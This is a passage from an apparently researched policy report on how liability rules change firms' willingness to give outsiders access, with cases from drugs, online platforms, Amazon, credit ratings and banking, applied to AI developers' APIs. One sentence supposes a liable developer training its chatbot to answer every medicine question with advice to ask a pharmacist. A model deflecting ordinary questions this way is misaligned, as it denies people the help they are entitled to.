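A generic manufacturer usually needs between 1,500 and 5,000 units of the original drug to show that its copy works the same way. Without a wholesaler to buy from, it had to ask the brand company, which would lose sales if the copy succeeded. Some brand companies refused, citing the safety programme. The generic maker Mylan sued the brand company Celgene in 2014 after trying for years to buy thalidomide and a related cancer drug, and the companies settled in 2019. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic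 makers having trouble getting samples.

The 2007 law already prohibited companies from using the safety programmes to block generic drugs, but it gave generic makers no practical way to force a sale. The CREATES Act of 2019 lets them sue if a brand company doesn't provide enough samples on reasonable commercial terms within 31 days of a request. For drugs with the strictest safety programmes, the generic maker must first get the FDA's authorisation. The court can order the sale and make the brand company pay a penalty of up to its revenue from the drug during the delay.

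Under the Act, the brand company is also not liable if a generic maker fails to handle the samples safely during testing. The brand company therefore can't reasonably refuse to sell samples for fear of having to pay for an accident in the generic maker's laboratory.

The brand company's motive has a partial parallel in AI. A developer that sells its own medicines chatbot may want to keep its model from rival builders, and a liability rule would give it a respectable reason to refuse them. It may also want to refuse academics, who don't compete with it for customers but may publish faults that embarrass it or help injured patients sue. In either case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer was really worried about safety or using it as an excuse.

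An AI model is also harder to share safely than a batch of pills. A generic drug maker needs a limited quantity for a known test, while a red-teamer may need to send thousands of varied requests, sometimes to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Still, the drug rules show that a government can restrict who handles a dangerous product while guaranteeing access for qualified testers.

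## What did liability do to online platforms?

American law largely shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of someone else's words. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) describes an early case in which people sued Google after a dishonest advertiser tricked them into paying for mobile phone services. The court dismissed the claim because of Section 230.

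Section 230 may not protect AI developers as it does platforms, because their models write the answers. But like a platform, an AI developer serves thousands of outside companies and can't watch all of them closely. Each exception to Section 230 is therefore a rough test of how such a company responds when it becomes liable for other people's conduct.

### What closed after FOSTA?

Congress removed part of the shield for claims about sex trafficking in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The law also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. An operator faces up to 25 years in prison for promoting the prostitution of five or more people, or for recklessly disregarding that the site contributed to trafficking. Victims of these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

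Some websites reacted before the law took effect. Craigslist closed its personal ads in March 2018, within two days of the Senate's vote, saying it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week.

FOSTA is far from strict liability. The crime it created requires intent, and many of Craigslist's personal ads came from people looking for dates, so the company would have had a reasonable defence. But the ads were free, so Craigslist lost no fees by closing them. DuPont had made a similar choice about implants.

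FOSTA's later effects are harder to isolate because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before the law took effect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that nobody could trace the changes in the market to one event or the other. The seizure came too late to explain what Craigslist and Reddit did in March, but political pressure might explain it. Craigslist had already dropped its "adult" section in 2010, when 17 state attorneys general demanded it, even though Section 230 was still intact.

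After April 2018, many operators of commercial sex sites shut down or suspended their American operations. Others moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mostly to Europe. Buyers and sellers scattered across smaller sites and social media, and no site became dominant nationally.

This made the trade harder to investigate. In a 2019 document cited by GAO, the FBI reported that it had become significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas evidence from a foreign site can take months or years to arrive. The FBI attributed the decline to the loss of Backpage, so the document is evidence about closing a large, familiar service more than about FOSTA itself.

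By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case for FOSTA's aggravated offence, partly because older racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. One person had sued for damages under the same section, and a court dismissed the suit. The GAO official responsible for the review told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it "may be premature" to call the law useless after three years. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* cites studies suggesting that FOSTA probably put sex workers in more danger, because some lost the websites they had relied on and had to work on the street.

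Craigslist kept its other sections open. An AI developer that feared a similar law might drop one sensitive use, such as sexual roleplay, and keep selling its API for everything else. The response to FOSTA also suggests that a developer might do this before any court had ruled against it, and even if the law required proof of intent.

### Did Amazon close its marketplace?

Amazon's marketplace is more like an API, because Amazon earns a great deal from the outside sellers it hosts and the lawsuits against it concerned ordinary injuries from defective products.

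Heather Oberdorf, one of the injured customers, bought a dog collar from an outside vendor on Amazon. When her dog lunged, a ring on the collar broke and the leash sprang back into her face, leaving her permanently blind in one eye, according to the Third Circuit's *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com* (2019). She sued Amazon for negligence and strict product liability. The trial judge ruled for Amazon because the vendor had listed and shipped the collar.

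In July 2019 the appeals court reversed that decision and held that Amazon was a "seller" under Pennsylvania law. It did so partly because neither Oberdorf nor Amazon could find the vendor, which left Amazon as the only company in the chain she could sue (JD Supra, *Third Circuit Holds Amazon Liable*). Section 230 blocked only the claim that Amazon had failed to warn her (Justia, *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc*, 2019).

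About seven weeks after the ruling, the full appeals court set it aside to rehear the case, and in June 2020 it asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to decide the question (Faegre Drinker, *En Banc Third Circuit Sends Online Marketplace Liability Issue to Pennsylvania Supreme Court*, 2020). The parties settled before the state court answered.

California's appeals courts went further, holding in two cases that Amazon could be strictly liable for products sold by outside vendors. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), Amazon had stored and shipped the product, a defective laptop battery. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), an overseas vendor shipped a hoverboard directly to the customer, so Amazon never handled it. The *Loomis* court thought Amazon was well placed to prevent accidents cheaply. The law firm Buchalter (2026) concludes that California courts look at the practical role a platform plays in getting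 a product to the consumer.

Amazon won elsewhere, including in a federal appeals court, which held in 2019 that it was not a traditional seller and so not strictly liable. According to *From Cart to Claim* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, state laws still generally did not hold marketplaces liable for outside sellers' defective goods in June 2024. Amazon therefore faced a serious risk of strict liability in one large state and uncertainty in others.

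Amazon's contract already required vendors to cover its losses from any claim, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2019) noted in a summary of *Oberdorf*. But that promise is worthless if the vendor has disappeared. On 1 September 2021, a few months after *Loomis*, Amazon changed two of its policies.

One change was to Amazon's insurance rule for sellers. They had previously needed liability insurance after selling $10,000 a month for three consecutive months, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Updates Insurance Requirements, A-to-Z Claims Policy*. Now a single month at that level was enough. Amazon tells sellers that the policy must provide at least $1 million of cover and name Amazon as an additional insured. The company also set up a network of insurers to offer sellers competitive rates.

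Amazon also began to pay customers directly for valid injury and damage claims under $1,000, which it said made up more than 80% of cases. It does not ask for the money back from sellers who follow its rules and have insurance. For larger claims, it may pay if the seller doesn't respond or rejects a claim that Amazon thinks is valid. Amazon described this as "going far beyond our legal obligations". GeekWire noted that Amazon introduced the policy as court rulings threatened to increase its liability.

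Amazon's marketplace kept growing. Outside sellers sold 54% of the units on Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, just after *Bolger*, according to the company's *AMZN Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020). Their share reached a record 62% in late 2024, slipped to 60% in early 2026, and recovered to 61% in the second quarter. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Regaining 1P Unit Share* (2026) attributes the drop to 60% mainly to Amazon's own grocery sales.

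This is fairly strong evidence that a large intermediary can face a real threat of strict liability without closing. Amazon had good reason to stay open, since it took in $46.8 billion from services to outside sellers in the second quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). An AI developer that earns much of its revenue from its API is closer to Amazon's position than to Craigslist's.

However, the sales figures are worldwide, while the clearest rulings came from one state. The figures also don't show which sellers gained. Large vendors may have replaced small ones that couldn't afford insurance, although the smallest, those with sales below $10,000 a month, didn't need it. Outside sellers' share might have grown even faster without the rulings.

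A developer could copy the insurance rule. If the six-person clinic firm had a $1 million policy, it could pay the patient's $100,000, and the developer would have much less reason to drop the firm. This would be difficult because insurers know far more about dog collars than about medical chatbots.

### What does the theory predict?

Economists have studied when a liable platform would screen its sellers, raise its fees or sell more products itself. In Hua and Spier's mathematical model, a platform hosts safe firms and harmful ones but can't tell them apart without an audit. The harmful firms earn more from each transaction and injure people more often. The platform can raise the fee every firm pays, or spend money to find and block the harmful ones.

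Suppose, using new invented figures for the clinic market, that a safe builder gains $30,000 a year from the API before fees and has a 5% chance of injuring a patient. A harmful builder skips testing, gains $40,000 and has a 45% chance of injuring one. If an injury costs $100,000, the harmful builder's expected damage is $45,000, which is more than its $40,000 gain, so society would be better off without it.

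Each builder will pay no more for access than its gain minus the damages it expects to bear, which depend on how much money it has.

| What a builder can pay after an injury | Most a safe builder will pay for access | Most a harmful builder will pay | Who leaves first if the fee rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $29,500 | $35,500 | The safe builder |
| $25,000 | $28,750 | $28,750 | Both together |
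| $50,000 | $27,500 | $17,500 | The harmful builder |

The middle row is the model's threshold, which equals the difference between the two builders' gains divided by the difference between their chances of causing an injury, here $10,000 ÷ 0.40. Above the threshold, a developer can drive out harmful builders by raising its fee. Below it, a higher fee drives out safe builders first, so the developer has to audit. A developer that isn't liable has no reason to pay for audits, because harmful builders pay the same fee as safe ones.

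Hua and Spier also find that a liable platform can spend too much on audits. Write *d* for the damage, *w* for what the builder can pay, *t* for the threshold, and *g* and *b* for the safe and harmful builders' chances of causing an injury. When *w* is below *t*, the best amount for the platform to pay after each injury is:

*d* − *w* − (1 − *g*/*b*)(*t* − *w*)

If a builder has $10,000, the developer would pay about $77,000 of the $90,000 the builder can't pay. Joint and several liability could make the developer pay all $90,000. It would then spend more on catching harmful builders than removing them was worth, because it would ignore the profits those builders lose.

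The right amount of liability is smaller, and sometimes zero, when people choose whether to buy. If buyers understand the risks and can see how carefully a platform checks its sellers, they will pay more on a safer platform, which gives the platform a reason to check even without liability. This pressure would be weak in the clinic case because patients can't see how carefully a developer vets builders.

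The model can't show whether a platform would close or switch to selling its own products, because Hua and Spier assume that serving firms remains profitable and give the platform no products of its own. Lefouili and Madio (2022) consider both possibilities in *The economics of platform liability*, though without a formal model or new data. They expect stricter liability to push marketplaces towards reselling and own-brand products, because a marketplace that buys goods to resell can inspect them first. A marketplace could make this shift gradually by raising sellers' fees or displaying its own goods more prominently. In an extreme case, small platforms might disappear while large ones became more vertically integrated.

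If the law exempts passive platforms from liability but not those that offer services such as storage and delivery, platforms have a reason not to offer those services. Making both kinds liable removes that reason. The 1998 Act on implant materials gave suppliers a similar reason to avoid involvement in their customers' products.

Amazon's figures give little support to the prediction about reselling. Outside sellers gained share even though Amazon already sold its own goods on the same website and could have moved towards reselling more easily than most companies. But strict liability never became the general rule in the US, and Lefouili and Madio were describing changes over the medium and long run.

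Liability doesn't always make access more expensive either. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) studies a marketplace where some sellers copy other companies' designs. The platform escapes liability if it screens sellers well enough and removes the copies it finds, so the rule is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Removing copies raises the profit on each original product, but it also raises prices, and some buyers leave. The platform's commission and the number of new products can each rise or fall, depending on how strongly buyers and inventors respond. If liability reduces innovation, the platform and everyone who uses it are worse off.

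Even if platforms screen more when they are liable, that isn't necessarily a reason to restore their protection from liability. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics no longer justifies such broad protection, because platforms can profit from harmful users and can now monitor them automatically.

### Why did platforms close their research data?

During these years, several large platforms restricted or ended the API access that academics had used to collect posts and study subjects such as misinformation. Liability for users' posts is a poor explanation for this, because Section 230 still protected the platforms from most claims about those posts.

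An academic's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. After newspapers exposed this in March 2018, Facebook sharply restricted the APIs that researchers used to study public pages and groups.

Facebook faced real legal risk from sharing people's data with outsiders, including academics. It was already under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which fined it $5 billion in 2019. Outside research doesn't add to output liability in the same way, because a researcher who asks a model about warfarin in a test injures no patient.

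Facebook offered academics a privacy-protected dataset as a partial replacement, but it took almost two years to arrive. In 2021 researchers learned that it left out about half of Facebook's American users, which undermined studies already under way.

Facebook also used its legal exposure to justify a more doubtful decision. In August 2021 it cited the FTC's order when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising. The FTC replied publicly that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The researchers' findings had embarrassed Facebook, and outsiders could not easily tell how much that had influenced the decision.

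Until 2023, academics could collect up to 10 million posts a month from Twitter for free. That ended a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Under the new prices, $5,000 a month bought 1 million posts, and packages for large organisations reportedly started at $42,000 a month. The motive looks mainly commercial, since Twitter was losing advertisers and AI companies wanted its posts as training data, and no new liability rule prompted the change.

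The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for data access, surveyed 167 researchers that September. According to Reuters, they reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had switched to other platforms. Researchers who had lost access were probably more likely to respond, so the survey shows widespread damage but not the share of all research affected. Many also feared that the company, by then called X, would sue them. In July it had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that published research on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech.

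Journalists and academics used CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, to see which public posts were spreading. Some of them published lists showing that right-wing commentators often drew the most engagement on Facebook, and company executives complained that the lists were misleading. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, had data that CrowdTangle had lacked, but only academics and non-profit researchers could apply for access, which excluded most commercial newsrooms.

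Legal exposure gave Meta a reason to keep CrowdTangle open. The European Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024, partly because the company was withdrawing the tool shortly before the European elections without an adequate replacement.

Only Facebook's 2018 restrictions had a strong legal cause, which was privacy law. Platforms restricted research access even though they kept their protection from liability for users' posts. If AI developers restrict researchers after a strict liability law passes, the timing alone would not prove that the law was the cause, since they might have done the same to save money or avoid criticism.

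### What did Europe do about it?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to platform data. It applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not cover access to an AI model through a developer's API.

The article creates two kinds of access. Under the first, researchers studying systemic risks in the EU can obtain data that is already public, such as posts and how many people shared them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and keep the data secure, but they don't have to work at a university.

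Internal data requires a longer procedure. A researcher at a recognised research organisation applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and then orders the platform to supply the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must propose another way to meet the request, so it cannot refuse outright over a vague worry about confidentiality. Researchers could not use this procedure until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

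Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, the first fine under the act. The fine covered X's misleading blue check marks, its inadequate archive of advertisements, and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. X's terms had barred eligible researchers from collecting that data independently. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data.

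The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a platform that refuses access risks losing far more than it would spend answering requests. But a study of an election loses much of its value if the data arrives two years late.

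## What did liability do in finance?

A credit rating is more like a chatbot's answer than an implant or a dog collar is. It is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, graded from AAA down to D for default, and investors who rely on a bad one can lose money. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business, and borrowers usually pay for their own ratings. In 2010 the US Congress made rating agencies liable for ratings that appear in certain public documents. The agencies responded by refusing to allow their ratings in those documents.

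### An exemption for rating agencies

A company that wants to sell bonds to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement names an accountant, engineer or other expert as the source of some part, that expert has to consent in writing. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can then sue the expert if that part was false or misleading, without having to prove that the expert meant to deceive them.

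The expert has a due-diligence defence, so its liability is not strict. It owes nothing if it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. The test is close to negligence, except that the expert has to prove it was careful.

The rating agencies rejected even this much liability. When the SEC was considering in 1977 whether to allow ratings in registration statements, the agencies said they would not consent, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009). The SEC got round the problem in 1982 with Rule 436(g), which exempted officially recognised agencies from section 11 but left them open to fraud claims. Opponents of liability had argued that it would make ratings worse, because agencies would rely only on information they could measure objectively. Supporters thought it would make agencies take more care.

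The exemption became harder to defend after the financial crisis. deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reports that within two years the agencies had downgraded 90% of the collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) that received AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007. Congress repealed Rule 436(g) in July 2010 through four lines in the roughly 2,300-page Dodd-Frank Act.

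### Ford's stalled bond sale

Moody's, S&P, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, all refused to act as experts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010). They would still publish ratings, but issuers could not include them in registration statements or a prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors. Fitch argued that ratings "embody assumptions and predictions about future events", which nobody can verify as facts.

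The refusal stopped public sales of new asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. Another SEC rule required the prospectus for such a bond to disclose its rating if the sale depended on one. Ford's finance arm had to halt a $1.082 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans.

On 22 July 2010, the day the repeal took effect, the SEC's staff sent Ford a no-action letter promising that, for six months, it would not recommend enforcement against Ford or other issuers that left the ratings out. Ford's sale went ahead. In November the agencies were still refusing, so the staff extended the relief "pending further notice" (SEC's *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010)).

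The freeze was dramatic, but few issuers were using the registered market at the time, as Cross (2010) noted on behalf of the SEC's staff in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*. The staff saw no meaningful effect on ordinary corporate bonds, which came under different disclosure rules.

Some people in the industry doubted that the agencies needed to refuse. Jerome Fons, who was helping to start a rival agency, told Scott (2010, *Big three rating agencies prohibit use of their bond ratings*) that they were overreacting. Partnoy (2017, *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*), a longstanding critic of the agencies, calls the episode a game of chicken in which "the SEC blinked first". He notes that agencies without official recognition had never had the exemption, and he could not find any case in which one of them had been liable under section 11. That doesn't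 prove the risk was small for Moody's, which had far more money and rated far more bonds, but the agencies refused before anyone had tested it.

Refusing also did the agencies little harm. Issuers still wanted ratings, and they could mention them without the agency's consent in term sheets and press releases that met certain conditions, according to Cooley's *New SEC CDIs Regarding Consents of Credit Rating Agencies*. Investors could still find out a bond's rating, but they lost the chance to sue over it under section 11. Like DuPont, the agencies had withdrawn only from the use they feared would get them sued.

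A House committee voted in 2011 to restore the exemption, but by early 2017 Congress had neither done so nor forced the SEC to apply the repeal. The relief was still in place in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it (Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022)). Nobody knows what would have happened if the SEC had refused the relief. Partnoy thinks the market might have shrunk, or some agencies might have agreed to be liable.

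### Did liability make ratings worse?

Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act did take effect. An investor bringing a fraud claim now had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. The SEC could also punish agencies more easily. These changes let researchers study how greater liability for an opinion affects its content.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Act, adjusting for each borrower's size, debts, profits and similar characteristics. The sample excludes financial companies and contains 26,625 announcements from January 2006 to May 2012, about 30% of them from after the Act.

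After these adjustments, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade (the range agencies consider relatively safe) were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a rating below investment grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. An increase of that size would raise a 40% chance of a false warning to about 55%.

Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A downgrade cut a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% after it. Reactions to upgrades did not change. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, so investors learned to discount the downgrades.

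Liability gives agencies a reason to rate low, because an agency may be sued for giving a high rating to a company that then collapses, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives. The effects were much larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P guard their reputations more carefully in those industries because they have more future income to lose.

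The evidence has weaknesses. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% as the economy recovered. The increase appears only after an adjustment for borrowers' improving finances, so it depends on how good that adjustment is. Also, no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of getting an investment-grade rating, even before the Act. By this measure, the agencies had no overoptimistic corporate bond ratings to correct, so more caution could only be counted as a mistake.

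deHaan disputes the conclusion after testing the ratings in more ways, including how well they ranked borrowers by risk and how early they signalled trouble. Between 2004 and 2013, the quality of corporate ratings held steady or improved. deHaan agrees that lenders relied on the ratings less after the crisis, but blames the damage that failed mortgage ratings had done to the agencies' reputations. Lenders' use of Fitch's ratings fell less than their use of the other two agencies' ratings, although Fitch's were no more accurate. Fitch had played a smaller part in the mortgage failures, so this supports deHaan's explanation.

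A third study suggests that the choice of comparison period matters. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam) examined 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014 and treated the crisis as a separate period. Bond prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues include the crisis in their "before" period, which could make later reactions look weak, although they report similar results after controlling for economic conditions.

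Jankowitsch and colleagues find that downgrades were more informative after the Act than before the crisis, but only for bonds that were simple to assess. They find no change for complex borrowers, such as financial companies or those with many lines of business, and suggest that investigating these borrowers still cost the agencies more than it was worth.

The studies agree more about the agencies' caution than about its effects, since deHaan's results also point to lower ratings after the crisis. Caution can hurt people outside a lawsuit. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, find that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings.

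A liable AI developer could make the same kind of change without closing anything, by training its model to answer every question about medicines with advice to ask a pharmacist. The clinic patient would have been safer with such a chatbot, but it would be useless to someone who only wanted to know whether to take a pill with food. Outsiders could at least measure the change, as these researchers did, if they could still ask the model questions.

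### What could the public still learn about the agencies?

Lawsuits over the crisis exposed some of what went on inside the rating agencies. In a case brought by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, a court ruled in 2012 that the investors had enough evidence for a jury to infer that the agencies had not believed certain ratings when they issued them.

An earlier ruling in the same case gave agencies a reason to publish widely. They had long claimed that ratings were opinions and so were constitutionally protected as free speech. In 2009 the judge rejected that defence for ratings provided only to a select group of investors, which he distinguished from ratings available to the general public. A developer might therefore weaken a free-speech defence by limiting its model to chosen partners, although a chatbot's private answer to one patient is not really available to the general public either.

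The Dodd-Frank Act also required the agencies to disclose their methods and the accuracy of their past ratings. The SEC examines each agency every year and publishes a summary, but usually leaves out which agency broke which rule. Partnoy requested the names under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC refused. Investors therefore can't use much of what the SEC learns to decide whose ratings to trust.

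### Georgia's lending law

In Georgia, liability extended to companies that had funded careless lenders. Mortgage lenders often sell their loans soon after making them, and the buyers pool the loans into securities. The Georgia Fair Lending Act took effect on 1 October 2002. According to ALTA's *Georgia lending law now toothless* (2003), it let borrowers sue over abusive lending against whoever had bought their loans, including holders of the securities.

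The buyers of the loans had not dealt with the borrower, just as a developer has not dealt with the clinic patient. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, announced within a week that it would stop buying high-cost loans from Georgia (Robinson, 2002, *Freddie Nixes Georgia High Cost Loans*).

In January 2003 S&P went further, announcing that from 1 February it would not rate securities whose pools included loans covered by the Act, because it saw no way to protect investors from the liability (Inman News' *S&P to reject some Georgia loans*, 2003). Moody's also balked, and by the end of January at least 26 lenders had left the state, according to AccessWDUN's *Second bond rating agency balks at Georgia's predatory lending law* (2003). That count doesn't separate honest lenders from the abusive ones the law was meant to deter.

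Fitch said it refused to rate these deals because losses under Georgia's law had no limit, so nobody could estimate them in advance. It was more comfortable with laws that capped the possible losses, such as one about to take effect in New York, according to National Mortgage News' *Fitch Won't Rate Deals with GFLA Loans*. The difference matters for the design of liability rules because a buyer can subtract a capped loss from the price it pays for a loan. DuPont had also complained of unpredictable costs when it withdrew from the implant market.

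On 22 January, Georgia's governor promised new legislation, and the state amended the Act on 7 March, just over five months after it took effect. The amendment limited buyers' liability but left lenders' liability in place, according to the NCUA, the federal regulator of credit unions. S&P resumed rating pools of new Georgia loans, although buyers of the most expensive loans remained liable for violations. S&P still excluded loans made during the five months under the original law, because the amendment did not apply to them (National Mortgage News' *S&P Won't Rate Interim Georgia Loans*).

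The law lost more of its reach in July 2003, when a federal regulator decided that it did not apply to national banks. A clause in the amended Act then exempted banks chartered by the state as well.

S&P faced no liability under the original Act. It refused to rate the securities because its job was to judge the risk to other people, and without its ratings they were hard to sell. An insurer could have similar power over AI. If insurers would not cover developers that supply health companies, a developer might drop the clinic builder even if its managers were willing to take the risk. GAO's 2004 report *Predatory Lending* concludes that liability for loan buyers may deter abusive lending but can also have negative effects. GAO adds that buyers can avoid some abusive loans by checking them before they buy.

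### Why did large banks drop small ones?

A bank in a small country often has no branch in New York, so to send dollars abroad for its customers, it opens an account with a large international bank, called its correspondent. The correspondent then handles payments for people it has never met, much as a developer that offers its model through an API answers questions from patients it can't see.

In the 2010s these payments became riskier for the correspondents. HSBC agreed in 2012 to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion, partly because weak controls had let Mexican drug traffickers launder money through it. BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for clients under US sanctions. Neither case involved strict liability, since the authorities accused the banks of serious failures or deliberate evasion. But a bank that wanted to avoid such penalties had to spend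 more on checking its clients.

Much of that cost is the same for a large client as for a small one. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a foreign bank properly costs $100,000 a year. A correspondent that earns $2 million in fees from one bank and $60,000 from another will keep the first and drop the second, even if both are honest. The six-person clinic firm could lose its API access for the same reason if a developer had to audit every health customer.

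*On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of the payments they handled grew. Banks retreated more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. That pattern is consistent with a fear of penalties, although low profits after the financial crisis also gave banks a reason to cut small accounts.

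The effects spread to companies that had done nothing wrong. In *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost correspondent banks. The exporters sold less abroad and made up only part of the loss through domestic sales, so their total revenue and employment fell.

Officials tried to reassure the banks without removing the penalties. In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, criticised banks for cutting off whole classes of customers instead of judging each one's risk. American regulators said in 2016 that correspondents had no general duty to investigate the customers of their foreign client banks. They added that banks fixed about 95% of the compliance problems regulators found, without any penalty. The number of correspondents was still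 falling in 2019, though more slowly.

### How the three retreats differed

| | Credit ratings | Georgia home loans | Correspondent banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Liability as an expert, with a due-diligence defence | Liability for abuses by the original lender | Large penalties for weak controls or evasion |
| Response | Agencies kept ratings out of offering documents | Agencies refused to rate pools with covered loans; some buyers and lenders left | Banks dropped many clients and kept others |
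| Move in-house | No | No clear sign | No clear sign |
| Effect on public information | Ratings left the prospectus but stayed public elsewhere | New pools with covered loans went without ratings | Some payments may have moved to channels that are harder to trace |
| Official response | Relief on the day the repeal took effect | Amendment after about five months | Reassurance over several years |

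Correspondent banking comes closest to selected-partner access, because large banks kept serving the clients that were worth the cost of checking. None of the three cases gives much support to the prediction that liability leads companies to take over their customers' work. That may not apply to AI, because a rating agency could hardly start selling Ford's car loans, whereas many AI developers already have a chatbot that could replace some of their customers' products.

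Officials seem to have responded faster when the damage was more visible. Ford could point to a billion-dollar sale that had stopped that week, and Georgia's governor could point to lenders leaving the state. Small exporters lost business gradually and in many countries, and their governments could not change American penalties. If liability led a developer to close its API to hospitals, paying customers would complain at once. If a few hundred academics lost access, no sale would stop, so lawmakers might take much longer to notice.

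## Are AI developers moving in-house, and is liability the reason?

AI developers expanded their own products quickly in 2025 and 2026. But Anthropic also earned far more from customers who pay by usage, including outside builders, according to the accounts it had to publish before selling shares. Developers shut some outsiders out in those years, but competition, fear of misuse and a government order explain the clearest cases better than liability does.

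### How much do outside builders bring in?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October 2026 to offer its shares to the public. The figures below come from an analysis of the filing, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

| Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
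| Customers who pay by use | $3.80 billion (83%) | $13.06 billion (80%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion (17%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |
| Share of the total sold through cloud companies | About 47% | About 48% |

Subscriptions pay for first-party products, such as the Claude chatbot. Pay-by-use revenue comes from API customers like the clinic builder, but also from companies that use Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Outside builders therefore bring in at most about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and probably a good deal less.

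Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's main business plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much.

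Anthropic has integrated vertically, since it now sells a coding tool as well as the model that other companies' coding tools use. But it still sells to other companies. Revenue from customers who pay by use was more than three times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 by September 2026. The six-person clinic firm would spend too little to be included in that count, so Anthropic could be pulling back from very small builders without these figures showing it.

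DuPont lost almost nothing by giving up implants, but Anthropic would lose most of its revenue by closing its API to all but a few partners. Its five largest customers supplied only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. Paying for that would take about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion.

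OpenAI has long depended mainly on its own chatbot. In 2024 its chief financial officer said that consumer subscriptions made up about 75% of the business. That was before families began suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, so the lawsuits can't have caused its reliance on the chatbot.

### Two customers that became rivals

In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct supply of Claude, which the startup's coding tool relied on heavily. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

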